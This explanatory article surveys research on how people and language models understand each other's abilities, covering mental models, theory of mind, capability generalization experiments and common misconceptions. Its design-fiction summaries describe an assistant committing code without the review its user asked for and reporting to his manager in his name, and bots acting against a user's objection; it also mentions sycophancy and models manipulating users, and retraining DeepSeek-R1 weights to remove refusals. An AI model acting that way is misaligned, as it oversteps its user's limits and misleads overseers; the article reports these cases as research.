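# How people and language models understand each other's abilities and limits

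## What mutual understanding between a person and a language model means

A language model is a computer program that replies to text with text, such as the one that writes ChatGPT's answers. People use it according to what they believe it can do. The program adjusts its answers to clues in the conversation about the person, such as how much they already know or what they want the answer for. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and machine learning study how each one's picture of the other forms, how accurate it is and what harm its errors cause.

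A person and a language model can each misunderstand the other in the same conversation. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example. The paper presents three design fictions by IBM researchers, which are short stories used to explore a technology before it exists. In one of them, "Referral Roulette", an employee named Kelly asks a human-resources chatbot for help on behalf of a colleague who needs to join a programme called First Market Leverage. The chatbot refers Kelly to a second bot. Kelly shortens the programme's name to FML, and a third bot takes FML for a kind of leave and recommends adding short-term disability leave. Kelly objects that the request isn't about leave, but the bot approves the leave anyway. A security bot then cuts off Kelly's IT access and gives Kelly thirty minutes to leave the building.

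Kelly thought the several bots behind the chat window were a single service that would remember what it had already been told. Each bot kept its own record of Kelly and passed on only fragments. Those records described an employee who wanted time off. Kelly's picture of the service is a *mental model*, and the bots' picture of Kelly is a *user model*. A user model may be explicit, like a saved profile, or implicit in how a system tailors its answers.

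### How a language model works and what it has in view

Developers make a language model in two steps. They first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, the network learns to estimate

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model writes by drawing a token from the estimated distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. As Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) explain in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, an answer is therefore a sample from a probability distribution, and the same question may get a different answer next time.

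A network with only this training continues a text, which may not help the person who typed it. Developers therefore train it further to act as an assistant, using examples of good answers and people's judgements of which of two replies is better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

During a conversation, the network uses what it learned in this training and the text in front of it. That text normally begins with instructions from the company that runs the product, which the person rarely sees, followed by the conversation so far. It includes nothing from earlier conversations unless the product has a memory, which is software that saves notes and inserts them into the text. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of such a memory for a simulation in which language models played both the user and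 the assistant. They gave the assistant five facts about the user, such as working hours in a hospital's payroll office, and told it that the facts came from earlier sessions. They did not tell the simulated user that the assistant had these facts. People can also be in this position, having to guess what information a system has about them.

### Cognitive maps and mental models

The psychologist Edward Tolman popularised the term *cognitive map* in a 1948 paper on rats in mazes. When rats had learned a roundabout route to food and then found it blocked, they tended to choose a new path that pointed towards the food. Tolman concluded that they had learned something like a map of the place, not just a sequence of turns. Later writers extended the term to any organised mental picture of a subject.

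The term *mental model* has two main sources, both from 1983. Philip Johnson-Laird argued in his book *Mental Models* that people reason by building a small internal model of a situation and checking what is true in it, rather than by applying the rules of formal logic. Donald Norman looked at how people use machines. He noticed, for example, that people using pocket calculators pressed the clear key more often than they needed to because they were unsure what the machine had stored. Saßmannshausen and Wagener draw on Norman's point that a user's model of a system often differs from the designer's, and that this difference causes errors.

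They also use "mental model" and "cognitive map" almost as synonyms, and the terms differ little in loose usage. "Mental model" is the better term for dealings with a language model, because a map records where things are, while a mental model can be run forward to predict what will happen. Someone about to give a chatbot a contract to summarise needs to predict what it will do with that contract, including which clauses it may drop. A cognitive map in the loose sense is then one kind of mental model.

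### Theory of mind, common ground and reliance

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict from them what the others will do. It doesn't require a theory in the scientific sense. The term comes from a 1978 paper on chimpanzees by David Premack and Guy Woodruff. Saßmannshausen and Wagener distinguish theory of mind, which concerns agents with intentions, from mental models, which concern systems and technologies. Chatbots are hard to classify this way because people use them as a technology but talk to them as they would to a person.

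Theory of mind has different orders. *Bridging the Gap*, by Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues, describes a story about a rubber duck from OpenToM, a theory-of-mind test for language models. Whether Sam thinks the duck is still where it started is a first-order question, and whether Sam thinks that Amy thinks so is a second-order one. Between a person and a language model, the second-order questions are what the person thinks the model believes about them and what the model thinks the person believes about it.

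*Common ground* is what the parties to a conversation take to be shared between them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), citing the psycholinguist Herbert Clark's work on dialogue, describes how people build it up through feedback, requests for clarification and confirmations. This process is called *grounding*. Kelly thought the abbreviation had entered the common ground, but it never had, and no bot asked what it stood for.

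*Appropriate reliance* means using a system's output when it is right, and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong. How often a person follows the system is a poor guide to this. Suppose a language model gives a hundred answers and eighty are right. One person accepts exactly those eighty, while another accepts sixty of them and all twenty wrong answers. Both followed the system equally often, but only the first relied on it appropriately. Ashktorab and colleagues note that published definitions of reliance range from adherence to advice to the share of correct or incorrect advice that people accept, so two studies of "reliance" may not have measured the same thing.

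### Mutual theory of mind

When a person and a language model each form a picture of the other, the two pictures influence each other. Wang and Goel (2022), in *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication*, describe this as a loop with three elements. *Interpretation* is what each party takes to be on the other's mind. *Feedback* is what each party says or does based on that interpretation. *Mutuality* means that each party's feedback shapes the other's interpretation. For example, a person who thinks a chatbot is simple will write simple commands. From those commands, the chatbot will infer simple needs and give simple replies, which confirm the person's low opinion.

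There is some evidence that people adapt how they communicate with AI systems. In *What should I say?*, Adkins (2024) surveyed adults about voice assistants and chatbots, and 68 of the 89 who answered agreed that they change how they phrase things to help an AI understand. The sample was small, and self-reports do not establish that the rephrasing helped.

Wang and Goel divide the process into stages named for what happens to the AI's picture of the user. In *construction*, the system infers the user's goals or preferences from what the user has written. In *recognition*, the user sees from the reply how the system has understood them, and also forms a view of its abilities. In *revision*, the user corrects the system, which changes its picture and should make the change apparent. Their running example is an agent that reads students' self-introductions on an online course and suggests classmates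 they might like to meet. A student who gets an odd suggestion learns something about how the agent has understood her and can correct the agent.

Two of their studies are relevant to the early stages. In one, they ran a virtual teaching assistant for ten weeks in a class of about 376 students, and every two weeks asked the students how humanlike, intelligent and likeable they found it. They then tried to predict these ratings from the wording of the students' questions. Wordier questions were associated with lower ratings, and more readable, more positive and more varied questions with higher ones. So the way people write to a system can reflect their opinion of it. But these are correlations from one class, and they don't establish that an assistant could reliably infer an individual's opinion or make good use of it.

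The other study examined recognition when the system gets the person wrong. Wang and Goel interviewed 20 college students and ran a survey experiment with 198 students. They showed participants personality descriptions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the descriptions themselves and made some deliberately inaccurate. When a description was wrong, some interviewees found some truth in it, some blamed themselves and others forgave the mistake. These reactions are a problem for the revision stage, because the system can correct a mistaken description only if the user objects to it.

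According to Weisz and colleagues, a mutual theory of mind adds three things to a pair of separate models: the person understands what the AI knows about them, the AI represents the person's mental model of the AI, and both can update their models through interaction. All three are missing in "Referral Roulette". Kelly cannot see what the bots have on record. No bot represents Kelly's belief that the bots are all one service, so none explains that a different bot has taken over the conversation. When Kelly objects, the record does not change.

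"Always Happy to Help", an optimistic story, follows an overworked programmer named Brian who gets an assistant, Al, with access to his mail, calendar and code. Al remarks early on that people tend to be sceptical about its capabilities, and suggests that Brian watch it work before deciding how much it may do unasked. In doing so, Al takes account of Brian's opinion of it. Al also reports what it did in his name while he was busy, so Brian can check.

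"Aim High, Stuart" describes a case in which only one of the two models is accurate. The assistant AimHigh predicts how Stuart would write code so well that it can finish his work for him. Once, it commits the code without the review he had asked for and tells his manager, in his name, that the job is done. Stuart is pleased. He lets AimHigh run a string of software jobs and eventually becomes vice-president of product management, a field in which neither he nor AimHigh has any training. AimHigh's user model is excellent for programming, but Stuart is ruined because his mental model of what AimHigh can do is inaccurate. The stories are useful for locating where a breakdown can begin, but they are not evidence of how often breakdowns happen.

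Ashktorab and colleagues, also at IBM and with Weisz among them, define the idea more strictly. Each party must have an *explicit* model of the other, with first- and second-order content, and each must be able to see and change the other's model. For example, a user might move a slider for "Python skill level" to correct the system's estimate. The definition is hard to meet because most people have never written down their mental model of a chatbot, so the system has nothing to inspect. Evidence for the benefit is also limited. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a word-game study by Katy Gero and colleagues in which players with a more accurate picture of their AI partner won more often, but that is a first-order result, and they concede that little research has tested what second-order understanding adds. They also warn that when a person's interests and a system's diverge, a system that anticipates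 what the person thinks of it is better placed to manipulate them.

### Whether the language model needs a theory of mind of its own

The word "mutual" suggests that the machine has a theory of mind too, and researchers disagree about whether it does and whether that matters. Those who think it does can cite psychological tests, on some of which language models have matched adults, though the models have failed when the wording changed. They can also cite experiments with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Hieu Minh Nguyen reviews these experiments in a survey in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). The probes could recover what characters in a story believed, and when researchers used them to steer the network's activity, the model's answers about beliefs changed markedly. Nguyen still calls the ability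 limited and fragile.

*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) argues that theory-of-mind tests measure the wrong thing in language models. Children acquire a theory of mind by hiding objects, playing peek-a-boo and watching faces, and they grow into people whose wishes influence their reasoning. A language model has learned from text about mental states, so on this view a test score measures how well it reproduces patterns in that text. The tests are also static, because the model answers questions about a story without having to interact with the characters. The paper concludes that for interaction to work, person and system must adapt to each other, and that a language model can take part in this without "having" a theory of mind.

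The argument combines two claims that are better kept separate. The first is about experience. Yin and colleagues respond to the probe results by arguing that structured representations do not prove consciousness, just as face-selective neurons do not prove that a brain region experiences faces. That is true, but psychologists usually define theory of mind as an ability, and Yin and colleagues accept that a system which tracks beliefs and predicts behaviour has theory of mind "in a narrow technical sense". They also support their claim by describing language models as retrieval machines, but this description rests largely on work from 2024 and before, so it is weaker evidence about current systems. The second claim is that test scores are a poor guide to how well a person and a system will work together, and it holds whether or not the system has experiences.

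Yin and colleagues cite as evidence Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2024), who teamed people with language-model agents on a real-time task in a shared workspace. Giving the agent a theory-of-mind capability did not significantly change team performance, and two-way communication sometimes lowered it. Yin and colleagues infer that people's understanding of the agent was what mattered, but they don't mention that the agent's theory-of-mind capability was one of the things that improved that understanding. The study therefore counts against the simple claim that modelling the person improves results, but leaves open the possibility that it makes a system easier to understand.

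Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested this more directly. They divided the model's job into two steps: estimating the person's mental state from the dialogue so far and the task, then using all three to choose a reply. Story tests score the estimate but not the reply, which is the only part the person receives. The researchers tested four techniques that raise story-test scores, two that use prompts and two that retrain the model. They applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B and all but one of the retraining methods, which they could not apply, to the much larger GPT-4o.

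No technique produced a statistically significant improvement when the models answered a simulated user's questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 83.18 per cent before and 83.43 at best afterwards, and one retrained version of Llama lost 6.55 points in physics. In counselling conversations, the GPT-4o versions improved significantly, but retraining made Llama's replies worse on safety and ethics. Gong and colleagues also had 100 people rank replies in live emotional-support conversations, and found that the gains were often too slight for users to notice. Both models are old and stronger ones may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a better score on a story test does not necessarily benefit the person in the conversation.

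Yin and colleagues are closer to Ashktorab and colleagues on the practical question than the titles suggest. Neither group thinks the machine must have experiences. They disagree about engineering. Ashktorab and colleagues want the system to carry an explicit model of what the user believes about it, while Yin and colleagues would judge the person and the machine by how they perform together, regardless of what the machine represents. Neither group cites an experiment that directly compares the two approaches.

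People may treat a language model as having a mind before anyone has settled whether it has one. Yan and colleagues tracked this message by message in 23,400 simulated conversations, distinguishing, for example, a user who treats the assistant as having a mind from an assistant that presents itself as having one. Giving the simulated user an anxious attachment style raised the share of user messages that treated the assistant as having a mind by 13.4 percentage points. Instructing the assistant to be sycophantic, by going along with the user and putting their comfort first, barely changed that share, but it made the assistant more often present itself as having a mind. The figures varied a good deal with the language model that played the user, and Yan and colleagues offer them as hypotheses to test on people.

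## How people judge what a language model can do

A shop owner who wants a language model to answer customers' emails cannot test it on every email that might arrive, so she tries a few and decides from the replies whether to let it handle the rest. People judge new colleagues in much the same way. This usually works because someone who can solve physics problems can normally do sums too, but a language model's abilities may not go together like that.

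In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term *human generalization function* for the rule by which people infer, from one of a language model's answers, how it will do on other questions. This rule affects which questions people give the model, and therefore how often they get a wrong answer. It differs from the calibration gap, which concerns people's confidence in an answer they have already seen.

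### Why a better model can do worse in use

Developers usually test a language model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Let t(x) be 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) be the weight of that question in the test. The model's score is the sum over all questions:

fixed test: Σ p(x) · t(x)

In ordinary use, people choose the questions. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), which is how often people give question x to the model f:

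actual use: Σ h(x | f) · t(x)

A new model can now change the result in two ways. It may answer more questions correctly, and it may lead people to ask different ones. What they ask depends on b(x | f), their belief about how likely the model is to get x right. Someone might, for instance, hand over every question on which that belief is above 90 per cent. The belief can change when they see the model answer some other question, x′:

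change in belief = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Vafa and colleagues compare two imaginary models. The first can do all of arithmetic and nothing else. The second can do all of arithmetic and also multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. Users correctly work out that the first model can only do arithmetic, so they give it only the 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets 100 per cent right. They wrongly conclude that the second model can do any mathematics, so they give it all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right, or 67 per cent.

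The lower percentage is not always the worse result, because the second model also gives twice as many right answers. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts c points, the first model scores 100 and the second scores 200 − 100c. The second model is worse only if c is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. That may be true of medical advice but not of suggestions about what to cook.

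Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is always possible when one model is at least as good as another on every question, provided that each gets some questions right and some wrong. The proof doesn't show how often people's real choices produce a reversal. To find that out, the researchers needed to know how people generalise.

### Which answers change people's minds

In Vafa and colleagues' online survey, participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a specific question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers did not name any model. They took the questions from two well-known benchmarks. MMLU has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains tasks that its makers picked because language models did poorly on them. The researchers used 22 of the BIG-Bench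 Hard tasks and collected 18,972 judgements across the 79 subjects and tasks.

For most pairs of questions, seeing a model answer one did not change people's estimates of whether it could answer the other. For example, someone who sees a model answer a question about a television sitcom learns little about whether it can add. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and showed participants more of those. The finished collection contains many more changed estimates than random pairs would have produced.

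People's inferences were fairly regular. When BERT was given two pairs of questions, one that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, it identified which was which about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4, given ten examples, did so 64 per cent of the time. BERT had been trained on thousands of the survey's answers, so the comparison does not establish that larger models are worse at predicting how people think.

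People revised their estimates of a model's ability more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted a 46 per cent chance that people would revise their estimate after an error and a 32 per cent chance after a success. The survey answers followed the same pattern. The difficulty of the question also seemed to matter. People were unlikely to change their view of whether a model could handle advanced chemistry after it got a basic question about colour right, but more likely to after it got that question wrong.

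Some of these inferences were mistaken. When Llama-2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, correctly worked out what share of extra income a household would spend, participants became more confident that it could do a line of arithmetic with small whole numbers, but it could not. It kept track of which football players had swapped positions, then failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality rests on but could not pick out which of two short stories described something clearly wrong.

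To compare models, Vafa and colleagues needed a measure that takes account of both people's expectations and the cost of mistakes. For a single question, let y be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let b be the person's belief that it will be right. The credit is

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

A model earns more credit for a right answer the more people expected it to be right, and more credit for a wrong answer the more they doubted it. The number α sets how heavily wrong answers count. Someone who gains one point from a right answer and loses α points from a wrong one breaks even at a confidence of α/(1 + α). With α = 1, they would use the model whenever they thought it more than 50 per cent likely to succeed, and with α = 99, only above 99 per cent. The researchers divided each model's total credit by the highest total it could have earned, which keeps the score between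 0 and 1.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models this way. GPT-4 scored highest at the 50 per cent threshold, with 0.569, and also at 90 per cent. At 99 per cent it scored lowest, with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model with 7 billion parameters, scored highest, with 0.392. They conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the change in ranking suggests. When α is 99, right answers hardly count, so the score is close to the average doubt people felt about the questions the model got wrong. On those questions, people would have given either model a little over a 60 per cent chance of success. Dividing by each model's own maximum also removes GPT-4's advantage of making fewer mistakes. The result therefore indicates that GPT-4's mistakes were slightly harder to anticipate than Alpaca's,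 but it doesn't establish that people would have been better off with Alpaca. The calculation also used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs, and the researchers estimated the scores from only 500 pairs of questions, a small sample for a difference of 0.013.

### Jagged capability and human projection

Llama's mistakes are examples of *jagged capability*, in which a system fails at tasks people find easy but succeeds at tasks they find hard. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 experiment with management consultants, but the observation is older, and roboticists know it as Moravec's paradox. A popular example from ChatGPT's early years was that it could pass an exam from an MBA course but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

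Examples of this kind go out of date quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, and reported that the best score by a leading model in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent. By September the best score was 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model takes the test. Most experiments on how people judge language models used models from 2023 and 2024, so those models' scores are out of date. The experiments are still useful for understanding how people reason, which may change more slowly.

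Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people misjudge AI systems through *human projection*, the assumption that problems people find hard or similar are also hard or similar for the system. Their explanation starts from what they call the ability model, which is roughly how an examiner thinks about a pupil. The pupil has a single level of ability in a subject, and each problem has a level of difficulty. The pupil is more likely to solve a problem if they have more ability or the problem is easier. Solving a hard problem is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one, and failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

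Some invented figures show why. Suppose half of all pupils are strong and half are weak. Strong pupils solve 90 per cent of easy problems and 50 per cent of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 50 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. After seeing one result, an examiner who reasons correctly from these figures would judge the pupil as follows.

| Result | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
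| Solves a hard problem | 83% |
| Solves an easy problem | 64% |
| Fails a hard problem | 36% |
| Fails an easy problem | 17% |

This is good reasoning about pupils. It goes wrong with a machine if the examiner uses the wrong scale of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the difficulty that a person perceives as a mixture:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ · difficulty for people + (1 − λ) · actual difficulty for the AI

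When λ is 1, the person judges the machine entirely by what people find hard, and when λ is 0, the person doesn't project at all. Dreyfuss and Raux see some sense in projection, because people who know little about how a system works have to start from something, and the obvious choice is what they know about other people. The ability model may also explain why most pairs of questions in the survey by Vafa and colleagues didn't change people's beliefs. People expect someone who is good at mathematics to be good at physics, but not necessarily at literature.

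To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict the machine's performance. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The adults solved 67 per cent on average, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

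Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 people small sums for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's success, and 222 others for predictions about a randomly chosen person. The first group gave ChatGPT about a 90 per cent chance on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65 per cent on the hardest, which was too low. For every ten-point rise in difficulty, predictions fell by about three points for ChatGPT and between six and seven for a person. Predictions also fall less steeply when people have a high opinion of ability, so the smaller drop for ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean that people projected only partly. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the drop was almost the same as for ChatGPT.

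Participants also revised their prediction about one problem after seeing ChatGPT, or the person, succeed or fail on another. As the ability model predicts, successes on hard problems raised expectations more than successes on easy ones, and failures on easy problems lowered them more than failures on hard ones. For ChatGPT, however, the problem's difficulty mattered less than half as much after a failure as after a success.

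### Delegating work after many observations

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that experience may not correct these beliefs as long as people keep thinking in terms of a single level of ability. For example, a company might use an AI system only for hard tasks, where it does better than the staff. The managers conclude that the system is more able than the staff, so they expect it to do better on easy tasks too and adopt it for everything. A company that never uses the system sees no results that could change a low opinion of it. In the mathematical model, a company whose managers project fully (λ = 1) never settles on using the system for only one kind of task, even when that would be best.

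Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in an experiment where participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI system, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were easy and half were hard. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66 per cent of each. Participants then made a final choice for ten problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI system.

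Some participants met the AI system as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the others, the researchers called it a "black box" and avoided any reference to humans. In the Morgan group, 34 per cent chose the AI for everything and 55 per cent chose the best division of work. In the black-box group, the figures were 15 per cent and 73 per cent.

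Choosing the AI for everything was only a small mistake here. At the stated success rates, the AI would solve about 13.2 of the 20 final problems, compared with 14.4 for the best division between people and the AI and 10.1 for people alone. A system with uneven abilities can be worth using for everything if the alternative is not using it at all.

These percentages also come from only 117 participants. In an earlier and larger sample of 309, the black-box description reduced full adoption but did not lead more people to choose the best division. Many participants in that sample seem to have misjudged which problems people find hard, so the researchers labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level for the second sample. The two descriptions also differed in more than humanlikeness. The term "black box" hints that people should not presume anything about how a system works, and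 it lowered their initial expectations. The difference in full adoption remained when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for those expectations. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that presentation affects how people generalise, but weaker evidence that the name and the typing caused the difference.

### Mistakes that no person would make

People also project onto a model their own sense of which things are alike. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the closest match to a parent's question in a store of questions with answers that people have checked, and shows that answer rather than writing a new one. When it fails, the parent gets a sound answer to a different question.

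Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about whether to install the seat in the front or the back doesn't help, but it is an understandable misreading of the question. An answer about the best brand of baby food doesn't help either, and it is much harder to understand why anyone would give it. The researchers collected five pairs of real conversations like this, in which parents had rated the two answers as equally useless but one as a far more reasonable misunderstanding.

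They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers and two bad ones. For half the parents the bad answers were reasonable mistakes, and for the other half they were unreasonable ones. Belief in Dewey's accuracy fell in both groups, but the fall was 80 per cent larger among parents who saw unreasonable mistakes, and the fall in trust was 75 per cent larger. At the end, parents could choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49 per cent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 per cent of the first group and 1.3 per cent of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is stronger evidence.

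Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as an error, since most of Dewey's answers are useful and an odd mismatch is weaker evidence of its quality than it would be of a person's. But the parents could not have known that, and without knowing how the chatbot found its answers, it wasn't absurd for them to think that a system capable of such a mistake might make others. Dewey is also closer to a search engine than to a model that composes its replies, and parents might react differently to an odd sentence in an otherwise relevant answer.

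### Do mistakes on easy tasks count for more?

Both of these experiments suggest that a system's failures at simple things would put people off. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams of three to seven boxes and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where success would earn them 50 cents. The bidding rules made it best to bid what the chance was worth to them.

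More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who saw errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw errors on complex ones bid 25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The result does not refute the ability model, because participants in the diagram experiment saw a pattern of successes and failures. In the mathematics experiment, a participant who learned that ChatGPT had failed an easy problem learned nothing else. In the diagram experiment, anyone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones, which is evidence of higher ability. With the invented figures for strong and weak pupils, the two observations cancel exactly, so a pupil who fails an easy problem and solves a hard one has a 50 per cent chance of being strong, as does a pupil who does the reverse.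 With other figures they would not cancel exactly, but the number of errors would still matter more than it does when people see only one.

Participants also had less to guess, because they had seen ten results and a summary of them, and the errors fell at one end of a visible scale from simple to complex. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a strange pattern if it is clear to them. People accept a calculator, for example, although it is far better than any person at arithmetic and can do nothing else. In the parenting experiment, by contrast, no visible rule separated the questions Dewey understood from those it didn't.

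The easy and hard diagrams probably also differed less in difficulty than the easy and hard problems in the mathematics experiment. A diagram with seven boxes takes more work than one with three, but most people can manage both. About 9 per cent of adults failed the easy mathematics problems that people saw ChatGPT fail, and 77 per cent failed the hard ones.

The results may also differ because Anthis and colleagues measured what people would pay, while Dreyfuss and Raux mainly measured beliefs. In a questionnaire, participants expected AI to be less useful after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones. People may think less of a tool and still pay almost as much for it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the parents who saw unreasonable mistakes also acted differently, although choosing a link cost them nothing.

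The diagram experiment could also have missed a real effect. Anthis and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of about five cents, and their estimate is compatible with a penalty for simple errors of up to about three cents, which is as much as two additional errors lowered bids. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on simple diagrams bid less than those who saw five on complex ones. This was an exploratory analysis of a subgroup, so it is only a hint, but it fits the idea that people who follow AI have stopped expecting machines to find the same things easy that humans do.

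### Describing a language model as a companion

Companies and journalists describe language models in very different ways. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the description changes what people believe. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos, each less than five minutes long, or no video. One video explained how a language model produces text, one presented the models as tools for particular tasks, and one presented them as companions. All three had the same narrator and graphics, and much of the same script.

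Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning (5.00 versus 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 versus 1.62), but not for bodily capacities such as feeling tired, which almost everyone rated at the bottom of the scale. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard.

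Even after the companion video, people rated language models' emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. Attributing more of a mind to the models also didn't make people trust them more. Trust in their output was highest after the tool video, at 4.77, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31, so describing a system in a way that makes it seem more like a person can also make it seem less dependable.

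In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and again found the effect of the companion video. Participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of an invented language model called Theta. Half its answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta about 75 per cent of the time, whichever video they had seen. The mechanism video lowered agreement only when Theta contradicted itself, to 57 per cent, compared with an average of 62 per cent for such answers across all groups.

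This result need not conflict with the delegation experiment, where presentation did change what people did, because the two experiments measured different decisions. Participants who met Morgan had to decide which kinds of problem to hand over before seeing any answer, so they had to rely on their general idea of the system. Theta's users could read an answer and an explanation, and judging whether these made sense helped them more than a video about language models in general.

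Using the system also lowered some beliefs. Participants who worked with Theta's answers after watching the companion video rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.41, against 5.83 among those who only watched it. These ratings were also lower across all groups in 2025 than in 2024, even though the models had improved. Chen and colleagues suggest that familiarity may be the reason. The two samples consisted of different people, screened in slightly different ways, so the comparison between years is less reliable than the effect of the videos.

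### Common misconceptions about how language models work

People judge what a language model can do by watching it work, and also by reasoning from what they think it is. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes informal theories that are common among researchers, journalists and the public. Each starts from something true and extends it too far. The list is useful for explaining why certain predictions fail, but Lin gives no figures for how widespread each theory is and doesn't test whether correcting them helps people predict what a model can do.

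The best-known theory is that a language model is "just autocomplete". That describes each step the network takes, but not what a product built around it can achieve, so someone who relies on this theory may expect too little. A product may let the network call other programs and read the results before it continues. GeneGPT, an early example that Lin cites, connected a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

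Each answer from a language model is only one sample of what it can produce, which includes rare continuations. This contradicts another theory, that a model can only produce the average of what is on the internet. Bland answers often reflect choices by the company that runs the product, such as settings that favour the most likely words and training that favours safe phrasing. A person who tries a model once, with the standard settings and a vague request, has seen only a small part of what it can write. Lin recommends varying the request and the settings before drawing a conclusion.

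Most of a language model's output recombines patterns from many sources, but models sometimes reproduce famous passages or standard phrases word for word, so the belief that they merely copy their training data also has some basis. People who think of a model as a lookup table will expect it to be reliable when the answer is in print and to fail otherwise, and both expectations can be wrong.

What a chatbot retains from a conversation depends on the product. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but the product may keep its own records. Some people think a chatbot learns from everything they tell it, so they expect a correction made today to still hold next month. Others think it retains nothing and assume that their personal details have vanished, when the company may have kept them.

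Institutions make similar mistakes. In policies current in April 2026, the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science warned authors that a language model trained on text up to a certain date may have incomplete knowledge. The warning is fair for a model on its own, but a product that searches the web can find later material, though it may misreport it. The model's training cutoff date is therefore a poor guide to what such a product can answer.

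The training that turns a network into an assistant changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Many people instead imagine this training as a thin filter over a neutral system, which could be removed to reveal what the model "really" thinks. Separate filters do exist, and from outside it can be hard to tell whether a filter or the training caused a response. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, refused to discuss certain political subjects in its official app partly because of its training and partly because of software that monitored the conversation. Other groups retrained the published weights and obtained versions that answered the same questions, so a refusal in the app was poor evidence of what R1 could do elsewhere.

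The last misconception Lin describes also has two opposite forms. Some people believe that language models think as people do, and others that they understand nothing. Lin argues that both views confuse competence at tasks with agency, which means having one's own beliefs, wishes and aims. People who hold the first view may take fluent conversation as a sign of sound judgement, while those who hold the second may refuse to believe that a model can solve a problem it has already solved. Lin's own position, that current models have no human-like understanding or consciousness, is open to dispute, but people can find out whether a model can summarise a contract without settling it. They can check its summaries of several contracts they already know, including some with a clause that would be expensive to miss.

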